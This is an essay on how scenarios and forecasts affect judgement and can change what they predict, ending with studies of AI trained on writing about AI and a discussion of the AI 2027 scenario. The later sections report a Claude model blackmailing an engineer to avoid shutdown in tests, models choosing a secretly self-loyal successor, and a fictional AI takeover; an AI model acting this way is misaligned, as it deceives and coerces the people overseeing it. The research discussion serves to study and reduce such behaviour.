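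Tetlock's experts and Hirt and Markman's participants both considered more outcomes than they otherwise would have. Considering more outcomes helps people who had fixed on one, but it can harm the judgement of people who were already open to several, as Tetlock's foxes were.

### What scenario exercises do to planners

By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenario planning, in which managers test their plans against several described futures. Three decades later, there was still almost no evidence that it affected their judgement. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched the literature and found only three experiments on the question, all with students. They also found a field study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and made more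 profit, but that may be because stronger companies are more likely to use scenarios.

Two of the three experiments measured confidence, with opposite results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had business students estimate ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident, but he had no control group. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in the control group, or in how well the students knew the subject. Whether either change improves judgement depends on whether people were too confident before.

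The third experiment is more favourable to scenarios. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate students of management and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of failure. Answering more consistently is an improvement, though the answers can still be wrong. Meissner and Wulf also found that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated that quality themselves, as Phadnis and colleagues note, so the result shows that they felt they had decided better.

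Phadnis and colleagues then ran three studies of their own with professional transport planners. American transport agencies invited executives, officials and other experts to one-day workshops on what the agencies should build over the next 30 years. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers assigned each expert to one scenario, at random within each type of organization. In the morning, experts with the same scenario met to discuss it, voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future, and answered the original questions again. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and votes, then answered once more.

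At a state transport department considering 16 possible investments, 55 per cent of 343 judgements had changed by the end of the day. At an ocean port considering 15 investments, 69 per cent of 285 had changed. The experts were no more or less confident overall. At the port, where the researchers could calculate average confidence, it went from 0.811 to 0.814. There was no control group, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because people who answer the same question twice in a week often answer differently. The port study found more changes, but it also used a finer scale, on which small inconsistencies are more likely to show up as changes.

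The morning results are harder to put down to inconsistency, because they had a direction. Among the judgements that changed at the port, 63 per cent became more favourable when the investment had done well in the expert's own scenario, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. When the investment had done badly, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Phadnis and colleagues take this as evidence that scenarios can move expert opinion, and it is. But the question was whether the agency should really build something, and the researchers had drawn the scenarios by lot. An expert's advice on a real investment thus depended partly on which story she happened to get, much as the students' predictions depended on whether they had imagined Carter or Ford. (The vote that classed an investment as useful also came from the same experts shortly before, and they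 may have wanted to be consistent.)

Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37 per cent of their judgements after the single scenario, compared with 71 per cent for all judgements. If scenarios reduce overconfidence, they seem to be least effective for the experts who most need that correction.

The most encouraging result comes from a federal agency, where 27 experts chose strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. The experts chose the least flexible strategy in 65 per cent of cases before the workshop and in 50 per cent afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 per cent. The experts may have considered more possibilities, since taking several futures seriously is a good reason to keep options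 open. This isn't yet evidence of better decisions, because waiting can delay roads that people need, and American engineers had given the country's roads a grade of D.

*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* uses an unsuccessful case to argue that scenario exercises can make an organization more attached to its existing strategy. A worrying scenario puts managers under stress, and they may relieve it with the same mental habits that kept the strategy in place. Neither one failed case nor a collection of successful ones can show how common this is.

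Schoemaker himself called the evidence for scenario planning "anecdotal" in 2004. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which he and Phadnis co-wrote, introduces a journal issue on the subject and calls the practice critical for strategists in times of radical uncertainty. That may be right, but none of the experiments above compared planners' forecasts with what later happened.

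### Knowing the plot

People who have read or written a scenario often report that they understand the subject better. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) gave a strong reason to doubt such reports in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. They asked people, starting with 16 graduate students at Yale University, to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants rated their understanding lower after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They later found it in undergraduates, and for natural phenomena such as tides.

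When Rozenblit and Keil asked about other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, familiar procedures or the plots of films, the ratings fell much less or not at all, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the illusion. People apparently know roughly how well they could retell a film but overestimate how well they could explain how a lock works.

A scenario has both a plot and a mechanism. A reader who can retell how a bank failure led to a general strike may mistake this for understanding how banks and unions affect each other. Rozenblit and Keil did not test this, but researchers could easily do so with their method, by asking readers to explain why each event in a scenario leads to the next, and what would have prevented it, before they rate their understanding.

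### Frightening stories about AI

Fear may add to these effects. In *The Rise of the Futurists* (2020), Montgomery and Nelson apply the psychology of judgement to the AI scenarios that American security agencies commission. They argue that people who read a frightening scenario tend to focus on how bad the outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, and that exotic disasters draw attention away from more probable dangers. Their best example concerns nuclear weapons. In 1960, 90 per cent of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Planning for that case encouraged governments to keep missiles ready to launch at once, which made an accidental war more likely.

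Montgomery and Nelson think that deliberately imagined futures are better than the unexamined ones people otherwise rely on. They cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which revealed that hospitals could not cope with a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Participants could apply these lessons to other epidemics, whether or not anyone ever released smallpox. However, Montgomery and Nelson picked this case because it went well, as Wack did with Shell.

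In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe crowd out public concern about AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or headlines about AI's benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

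This is good evidence against a claim that critics of such warnings had often made without evidence. The experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance. But a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a government can pay for both, so the finding does not settle what happens to budgets or parliamentary time. The experiments also used headlines, which are much shorter than scenarios and have hardly any plot. They measured changes in readers' beliefs or feelings, but whether the readers' concern became more appropriate depends on how large the risks are, and readers learned little about that from a headline.

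### A trial that could tell

Evidence would show that scenarios improve understanding only if people who read them gave better answers than similar people who spent the same time on something else. Nobody seems to have run such a trial on a large scale, but it would not be hard to design.

Take people who make decisions in some field, such as energy, and divide them at random into four groups. One reads a single detailed scenario, and another reads several contrasting ones of the same total length. A further group reads a plain briefing with the same facts and causal claims as the scenarios, so that the researchers can separate the effect of a story from the effect of information. The rest read about something unrelated. Before and after, and again some months later, everyone does the following:

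- gives probabilities for a large number of events that will happen or not within a year, which the researchers then score with the Brier score
- gives probabilities for sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, to see whether they still add up to 1
- lists whatever else might happen, and judges who do not know which group wrote each list decide which items are new and plausible
- answers what-if questions about past changes of policy in places that the researchers do not name, where the results are on record
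- says how confident they are, and how well they understand the field.

The past cases allow a further test. For each case, the researchers could write two equally vivid scenarios, one whose account of cause and effect turned out to be right and one whose account turned out to be wrong, and assign them to readers at random. If the right scenario improves readers' judgement and the wrong one worsens it by as much, readers are only absorbing the opinions in the scenarios, and the scenarios' value depends entirely on how accurate those opinions are. If readers of the wrong scenario also improve, or at least do not get worse, then thinking it through has itself helped them. That result would strongly support the claim that a scenario need not be accurate to be useful.

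The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two groups at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

*n* = 16(*s*/*d*)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the researchers want to detect an improvement of 0.01, they need about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 in all. Few fields have that many experts to spare. A cheaper design would have each expert read scenarios on some topics and briefings on others, so that the same person serves in more than one group. The questions also need to be numerous and varied. If they all concerned one oil crisis, the people who had read about an oil crisis would look wise or foolish depending on a single event.

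Even a successful trial would cover only questions whose answers someone can check. A scenario set in 2060 might help readers reason well about next year's electricity prices and still mislead them about 2060.

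## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A scenario that changes how people judge the future may also change what they do about it. If enough of them act differently, the events in the scenario become more or less likely, so the scenario's effect on readers changes its accuracy. The same applies to any public forecast about people.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described how a false forecast can come true because people believe it. In his parable, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The encyclopedia entry *Self-fulfilling prophecy* quotes his contrast with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. In one of his examples,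 white trade unionists excluded black workers because they thought of them as strikebreakers. The excluded workers then had little choice but to take jobs at factories where union members were on strike.

By Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling forecast has to be false at first. If a bank is already insolvent, someone who predicts its failure is simply right. A self-defeating forecast would have come true if nobody had heard it, but fails because people act on it. For example, a radio station that predicts a traffic jam on the main road may send enough drivers elsewhere to keep the road clear.

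Both definitions depend on what would have happened without the forecast, so nobody can identify either kind from the outcome alone. This is a problem for anyone who judges models by their predictions, since a forecast may come true only because people believed it, and one that fails may have been a good warning that people heeded.

Performativity is the wider term for the power of a model or forecast to change what it describes. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* traces the idea to the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that someone who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not reporting on a marriage. The French sociologist Michel Callon later applied it to economics.

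### Forecasts that survive their own announcement

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people can react in ways that make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that such reactions don't by themselves rule out accurate forecasts, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can sometimes allow for it.

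Suppose that a health office announces a probability *p* that the town's hospital will run out of beds this winter. The higher the figure, the more people get vaccinated or stay at home when they are ill, so the actual probability is

*f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

If the office announces 0, the probability is 0.8. If it therefore announces 0.8, people take precautions and the probability falls to 0.32. If it then announces 0.32, people relax and the probability rises to about 0.61. The forecast comes true only when *p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. Mathematicians call this a fixed point of *f*.

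The general argument assumes only that *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. The gap *f*(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative when *p* is 0 or positive when *p* is 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. So the gap must be zero at some *p* from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that *p* comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

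People do not always react smoothly, however. Suppose they ignore any forecast below 0.5 but take full precautions at 0.5 or above, so that the event's probability is 0.8 if they ignore the forecast and 0.2 if they take precautions. No announced figure then comes true. Schelling's counters had a sharp threshold of this kind. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, nonetheless held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases that look self-defeating.

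The 1954 proofs also did not show how to find the right figure when the forecaster doesn't know *f*. The office could announce a figure, estimate the probability that results, and announce that estimate next time. Each estimate would require many similar winters or towns. Starting from 0.8, this method gives 0.32, 0.61, 0.44 and so on, approaching 0.5. But if the reaction were *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, it would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

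*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently if she can choose them partly at random, even when a small change in the forecast changes people's reactions abruptly. In the threshold example, the office could toss a coin each winter to decide whether to announce 0.49 or 0.5. The hospital would run out of beds in 80 per cent of the winters with the lower forecast and 20 per cent of those with the higher one, or half of all winters. Both forecasts round to 0.5, so anyone who checks them to the nearest tenth would find them perfectly calibrated. This calibration is a limited achievement, because neither figure is the true probability in the winter when the office announces it.

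### When several forecasts would come true

Now suppose that the forecast is about a bank failure, and that the more likely failure seems, the more depositors withdraw their money. Let

*f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

Setting *f*(*p*) equal to *p* and rearranging gives *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0, so forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 come true. The bank survives if a respected analyst says that it is certain to survive, and fails if she says that it is certain to fail. The forecast of 0.5 is unstable. If she announces 0.6, the probability becomes 0.648. If she then announces 0.648, it becomes 0.716, and further revisions take it towards 1. Starting from 0.4, revisions take it towards 0.

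All three forecasts are calibrated. The middle one has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while the other two get a perfect 0. An analyst who judges by accuracy alone therefore has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank to the one that ruins it.

The middle forecast also shows the risk of relying on calibration. The bank does fail half the time when she announces that forecast, but its expected score is the worst that any announcement could get in this example. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that even when only one forecast fits the outcome it causes, that forecast can have a higher expected error than every alternative.

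### Gaining accuracy by changing people

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this problem into machine learning, where researchers had usually assumed that a program's predictions do not affect the data it later receives. In their main example, a bank predicts that a customer may not repay a loan, so it charges her more interest. The higher rate makes repayment harder, so the prediction helps to cause the default.

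They measure a predictive model by its performative risk, which is its average error on the outcomes that its own use brings about. If *θ* stands for the model's settings, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of outcomes when people use it, and *ℓ* for the error, the performative risk is

PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*), with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

A model is performatively optimal if no other settings have a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other settings would have done better on the outcomes it caused. A bank that retrains a stable model on new data gets the same model back.

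Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. In an invented version about loans, half of a bank's applicants are risky and half are safe. If the bank forecast a 50 per cent chance of default for everyone, 70 per cent of the risky group and 30 per cent of the safe group would default. Each percentage point the bank adds to its forecast for the risky group raises that group's default rate by a fifth of a point, and each point it subtracts from its forecast for the safe group lowers that group's rate by the same amount.

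The stable forecasts, 0.75 for the risky group and 0.25 for the safe one, are exactly right and have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. But the bank would do better by announcing 0.83 and 0.17. The default rates would then be about 77 and 23 per cent, so both forecasts would be exaggerated, yet the expected score would be about 0.183. Exaggerating improves the score because it makes more of the risky customers default and fewer of the safe ones, so individual outcomes are easier to predict.

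In the hospital example, the announcement that is best for patients gets the worst score. If the office says a shortage is certain, the probability of one falls to 0.2, the lowest it can reach. No shortage then occurs in 80 per cent of winters, so the announcement has an expected Brier score of 0.8. The honest forecast of 0.5 scores better, at 0.25, but leaves the probability of a shortage at 0.5.

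*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that stability is easier to certify and that the main methods for reaching it require only retraining. These are practical reasons to prefer stability, but neither shows that a stable forecast is good for the people it is about. Perdomo suggests that forecasters should rethink what they want predictions to achieve and choose their measure of error accordingly. Doing so would require them to say openly which outcomes they prefer.

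### Option prices

The best-known real case comes from finance. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at an agreed price by a certain date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, published a method for calculating what an option should cost. It uses the share's current price, the agreed price, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share's price tends to vary.

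The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in 2006 that the model became more accurate partly because traders used it. A trader who trusts the model buys options priced below its figure and sells those priced above it, which pushes prices towards the figure. *Austinian model evaluation* (van Basshuysen 2023) summarizes evidence that, before the model appeared, actual prices differed a great deal from those it would have predicted, and that the differences shrank rapidly afterwards.

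This timing is consistent with MacKenzie's account but does not prove it. A model might simply be good at predicting prices that would have arisen anyway, and van Basshuysen says that ruling this out took considerable effort. Some of the early differences may also have shrunk because traders were gaining experience, as Chicago's options exchange had opened only in April 1973. The model's fit to market prices worsened again after the stock market crash of October 1987, when traders began to charge more for protection against large falls than the model implied.

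By the mid-1980s the model would have done well on Friedman's test. But its record came from a market full of people who used it, so that record was a poor guide to how prices would move if people stopped using it.

### Judging a model by the change it brings about

The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen thinks performativity, a model's effect on its target, can be a purpose of the model as well as a nuisance. Austin held that an apology or a promise is "happy" or "unhappy", rather than true or false, depending on whether the speaker achieves what she meant to do. Van Basshuysen combines this with Parker's view that a model should be adequate for its purpose. He argues that if people use a model to change its target, one can judge the model by whether they succeed.

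His main example is the branch of economics that designs auctions, school admissions and schemes for matching organ donors with patients. These economists change the institution to fit the model, rather than the reverse. They write rules under which people do best by revealing what they want, and governments or hospitals then adopt the rules. Success has to be judged case by case. Some European governments copied Britain's successful auction of mobile phone licences without paying enough attention to local differences, and their auctions failed.

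One objection is that the model only predicts what each policy would do, while the policymaker brings about the change. Van Basshuysen replies with an imagined vaccination campaign. Modellers advise the government to pay people to get vaccinated and predict that enough people will then do so. Uptake reaches the target, but people wanted to protect their families and would have got vaccinated without the money. The prediction was true, but using the model did not raise uptake. He adds a version in which people do get vaccinated for the money, because the payments have displaced their concern for others. The model's explanation is then true as well, but uptake is still no higher than it would have been without the scheme.

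This shows that making a correct prediction is different from causing a change. But the evaluator still has to consider accuracy. To find out whether the payments made a difference, she has to estimate how many people would have been vaccinated without them, and that estimate can be wrong. The same difficulty arose with Shell's claim to have gained billions of dollars from its scenarios.

A more serious objection is that van Basshuysen's standard seems to allow useful falsehoods. The health office could claim that a shortage of beds is certain and be praised for the lives it saved. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argue that performativity is never a legitimate purpose for a model, because a democratic public needs models to weigh the costs and benefits of a policy. Scientists who build a model to steer people towards an outcome have already decided which outcome is desirable, and their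 own estimates of the costs are biased too. The preprint *Performative Paternalism* describes the charge as one of passing off value judgements as just "following the science", and reports that van Basshuysen and three co-authors expressed a similar worry in 2021.

van Basshuysen replies that the fault lies in the deception, not in the purpose. A policymaker who reads an honest model weighs the options before the policy has had any effect, so the later effect cannot distort her judgement. When a model influences the public directly, people may revise their choices as others act. For example, someone may decide against vaccination once enough of her neighbours have been vaccinated. But she can still be right about the risk at the moment when she decides. A modeller who exaggerates the risk to raise uptake further imposes her own values on the public, and he agrees that this is illegitimate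 even if it does some good.

There is also a practical reason for honesty. In the later *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen says that a model or forecast's power to change its target depends on its reach, on whether people accept it, and on its relevance to them. If the health office announces every winter that a shortage is certain, and one occurs only every fifth winter, people will stop accepting its forecasts. The formula *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p* will then no longer describe how they react.

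But a ban on deception does not settle which forecast the analyst should make about the bank. She can say that it will survive or that it will fail, and either forecast will come true if she makes it, so she can decide the fate of everyone's savings without saying anything false. Most people would want her to save the bank. If the forecast were about a strike or an election, they would disagree about what she should do, and Winsberg and Harvard's worry would apply even though she was honest.

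### Conditional forecasts and the epidemic of 2020

A forecaster can avoid this problem by announcing how the outcome depends on what people do, instead of a single figure. The bank's analyst can say that the bank will survive if depositors leave their money in and fail if most of them withdraw it. The public's reaction determines which condition is met, but it does not falsify this conditional forecast. The forecast also leaves the choice to the public, which should satisfy some of Winsberg and Harvard's demands.

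The most disputed example is a report on COVID-19 that Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. The team estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die if governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour of their own accord. The report called this condition unlikely. The main assumptions were that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9 per cent of those infected would die. In the simulation, about 81 per cent of the population caught the disease. A rough check for Britain's 66 million or so people gives

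66 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 480,000

which is close to the team's figure. The team also estimated that milder measures, such as isolating the sick and protecting the old, would roughly halve the number of deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain. They recommended stricter measures that would bring the epidemic under control, and the British government ordered a lockdown a week later.

By early January 2022, the United Kingdom had counted about 150,000 deaths. Some critics compared this with the forecast of 510,000 and called the forecast a failure. Defenders answered that the forecast depended on a condition that had not been met. They are right that the comparison does not refute the forecast, but it does not confirm it either. Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues, in *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*, describe how governments used scenarios of unchecked spread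 to justify strict quarantines, which limited the spread and kept the scenarios from coming true. On that account, one would expect a low death toll if the forecast was accurate and people heeded it, but also if the forecast was far too high.

A better criticism is of using the 510,000 figure as a baseline, since many people would have stayed at home without an order once they saw hospitals filling up. If voluntary caution alone would have limited deaths to 300,000 (an invented number), then official measures and vaccines saved about 150,000 lives, not the 360,000 found by subtracting the actual toll from the report's figure. Readers who treated the worst case as what would have happened without a lockdown therefore credited the government with lives that people saved through their own caution. The report did not claim that this subtraction would measure the effect of a lockdown.

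Researchers can still partly test a forecast whose condition was not met. They can check its parts, for example by using blood tests to estimate how many people have been infected and what share of them died. They can look at places that came closer to meeting the condition, although those places may have younger populations or less crowded homes. If the forecaster also described what would happen under the policy the government chose, they can compare that description with what happened. But they cannot observe Britain in 2020 with everyone carrying on as normal, so they always need another model to estimate what would have happened.

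A conditional forecast has a further problem when the condition is a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that economic models estimate relationships from past behaviour, and that people may behave differently once the policy changes. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that modelling for policy requires a stable world, even though its purpose is to justify changing that world. Hausman's worry about new conditions applies here, because the model's own users create them.

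Publishing a conditional forecast can also change whether people meet the condition, though not always in the way its author hopes. Climate scientists have worked to narrow the range of warming that would follow a given rise in carbon dioxide. Derbyshire and colleagues fear that a narrower range makes its upper limit look like a firm ceiling, which could weaken people's motive for cutting emissions. They argue that this could happen but don't measure the effect.

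### When AI systems learn from writing about AI

In all these cases, people change an outcome because they believe a forecast or act on it. A forecast about AI might affect its outcome more directly. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, to predict enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. Some of this text describes AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. If a model learns from it how an AI system is supposed to behave, warnings about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, could help produce such AI. The AI researcher Alex Turner calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. Some critics have argued more broadly that the scenario *AI 2027* could be self-fulfilling.

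Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of the idea. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters, far smaller than leading systems. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and only the material about AI differed:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the team removed most text about AI, whether or not it was negative, along with passages about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This affected about 9 per cent of the documents.
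- For another model, they added invented documents in which AI systems choose a harmful action. These made up about 1 per cent of the text.
- For the last, they added the same proportion of documents in which AI systems face similar situations and behave well.

The team then gave each model thousands of short dilemmas with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one example, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. An AI system wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The added documents covered situations from the article questions but not from the textbook questions, so the textbook questions tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

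| Training text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Adding stories of misbehaviour raised the share of misaligned answers by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. Adding stories of good behaviour lowered it by more than thirty points on both. Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable text too, so this does not show that the negative text was responsible.

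Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, of the kind developers use to make a model helpful and safe before release. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still gave misaligned answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI now did better than the unfiltered one. The team suggest that a model may be easier to correct if it has already learned to recognize bad behaviour. But when they added documents about misaligned AI only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm persisted.

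These results come from small models choosing between two written answers, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the training to see how much the figures vary by chance. A model that picks the harmless answer may still act harmfully when it has tools and a long task.

The AI company Anthropic has tested its larger Claude models in fictional situations. In one, a model that is about to be shut down has access to a company's emails and can blackmail the engineer responsible for the shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think that Claude's safety training at the time covered too few situations in which it acted on its own. They suggest that Claude treated the prompt in such a test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its training text had led it to expect of an AI character. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often in a related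 test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

They then trained a model on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given the same later training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

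Anthropic has also made a stronger public claim, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The blog concludes that a positive view of the world has never been more valuable to society. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* show that adding good stories reduces blackmail, but they do not establish its source, because good stories could reduce it whatever the cause. Training Claude to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked even better, reducing misbehaviour in the tests almost to zero, even though that material was not about evil machines.

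Even if the claim is true, it does not follow that people should stop writing about the dangers of AI. Developers choose what their models learn from, and can add good examples or filter out bad ones themselves. Many of the helpful documents in Tice and colleagues' study also address these dangers, describing an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Neither team ran the most direct test, which would be to remove only the negative writing about AI from a large model's training text.

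## AI 2027 judged by both standards

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a widely read story about AI systems that turn against their developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. They say their goal is "predictive accuracy", but they also hope to start a broad conversation about where AI is heading. Readers have judged the scenario by both standards, often without saying which one they were using.

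### Two endings

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that are especially good at AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 per cent faster with the systems' help than they would without AI, and a year later they improve three times as fast. China brings its AI researchers together under state control and steals one of OpenBrain's models. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. The company's staff find signs that the systems have goals of their own, somebody leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

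In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. The AI systems design successors that share their goals, governments and companies come to depend on them, and robots build factories that build more robots. In 2030 the systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which happens to work, and people survive.

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. Its authors wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next one, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and did it again. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then a second one to show how things could go better from roughly the same premises. Working forward in this way left them less freedom than a novelist who knows how the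 book must end, but they still chose what happened at every step.

### Likely, plausible or typical

Lifland explained the aim more fully to Filan in 2026, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the most important matters, such as whether the AI systems would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They also had to fill in many specifics that they knew were improbable. For example, they had to give the AI systems some goal, so they had the systems come to value power, and other things useful for almost any purpose, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this outcome a probability of maybe 10 or 20 per cent, which can still be the best single guess when there are many possibilities.

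He also pointed out that choosing the most likely event at each step can give a poor picture of the whole. Suppose that there is a 3 per cent chance every month of something extraordinary. In any given month it probably won't happen, so an author who always chose the likelier course would write three years without a single extraordinary event. But the chance of at least one in 36 months is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

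A typical three-year period would therefore include an event that was unlikely in the month it happened. In hindsight, Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more such events, although critics would then have had more to attack.

Predictive accuracy is hard to define for a scenario with as many steps as *AI 2027*. The full sequence was almost certain not to happen, as Kokotajlo readily says. The scenario also includes details its writers knew were improbable, and many of those should turn out wrong. If AI systems turn out to have a different goal from the one in the scenario, that is almost no evidence against people who gave the scenario's goal a probability of 10 or 20 per cent. Checking whether the main trends turn out as described is fairer, but someone has to decide which claims are the main ones, preferably before the results are known.

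Many readers treat the year in the title as a main claim, but the team considered it less central. When they began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that is better than top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was about 2031, although the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Lifland told Filan that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

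### The model behind the date

The scenario came with research supplements, including a computer model of when AI systems would be able to take over coding. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Hausman recommends this kind of inspection when a model has no track record.

The model starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given reliability, in this case 80 per cent. The modellers put the horizon in early 2025 at 15 minutes and asked when it would be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. They divided most of their probability about equally between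 two curves. On one, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. On the other, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, *n* doublings on this second curve take

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 45(1 − 0.9^*n*) months

This total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The curve therefore largely determines the forecast date, whatever horizon a superhuman coder is assumed to need. One of the forecasters thought that a month and a half would be enough, while Lifland chose ten years. Counted in working hours, these are about 10 and 16 doublings from 15 minutes. They take 29 and 37 months on the accelerating curve, compared with 45 and 73 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months. In the model, AI also speeds up AI research, which brings all these dates forward. When a Reddit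 user changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

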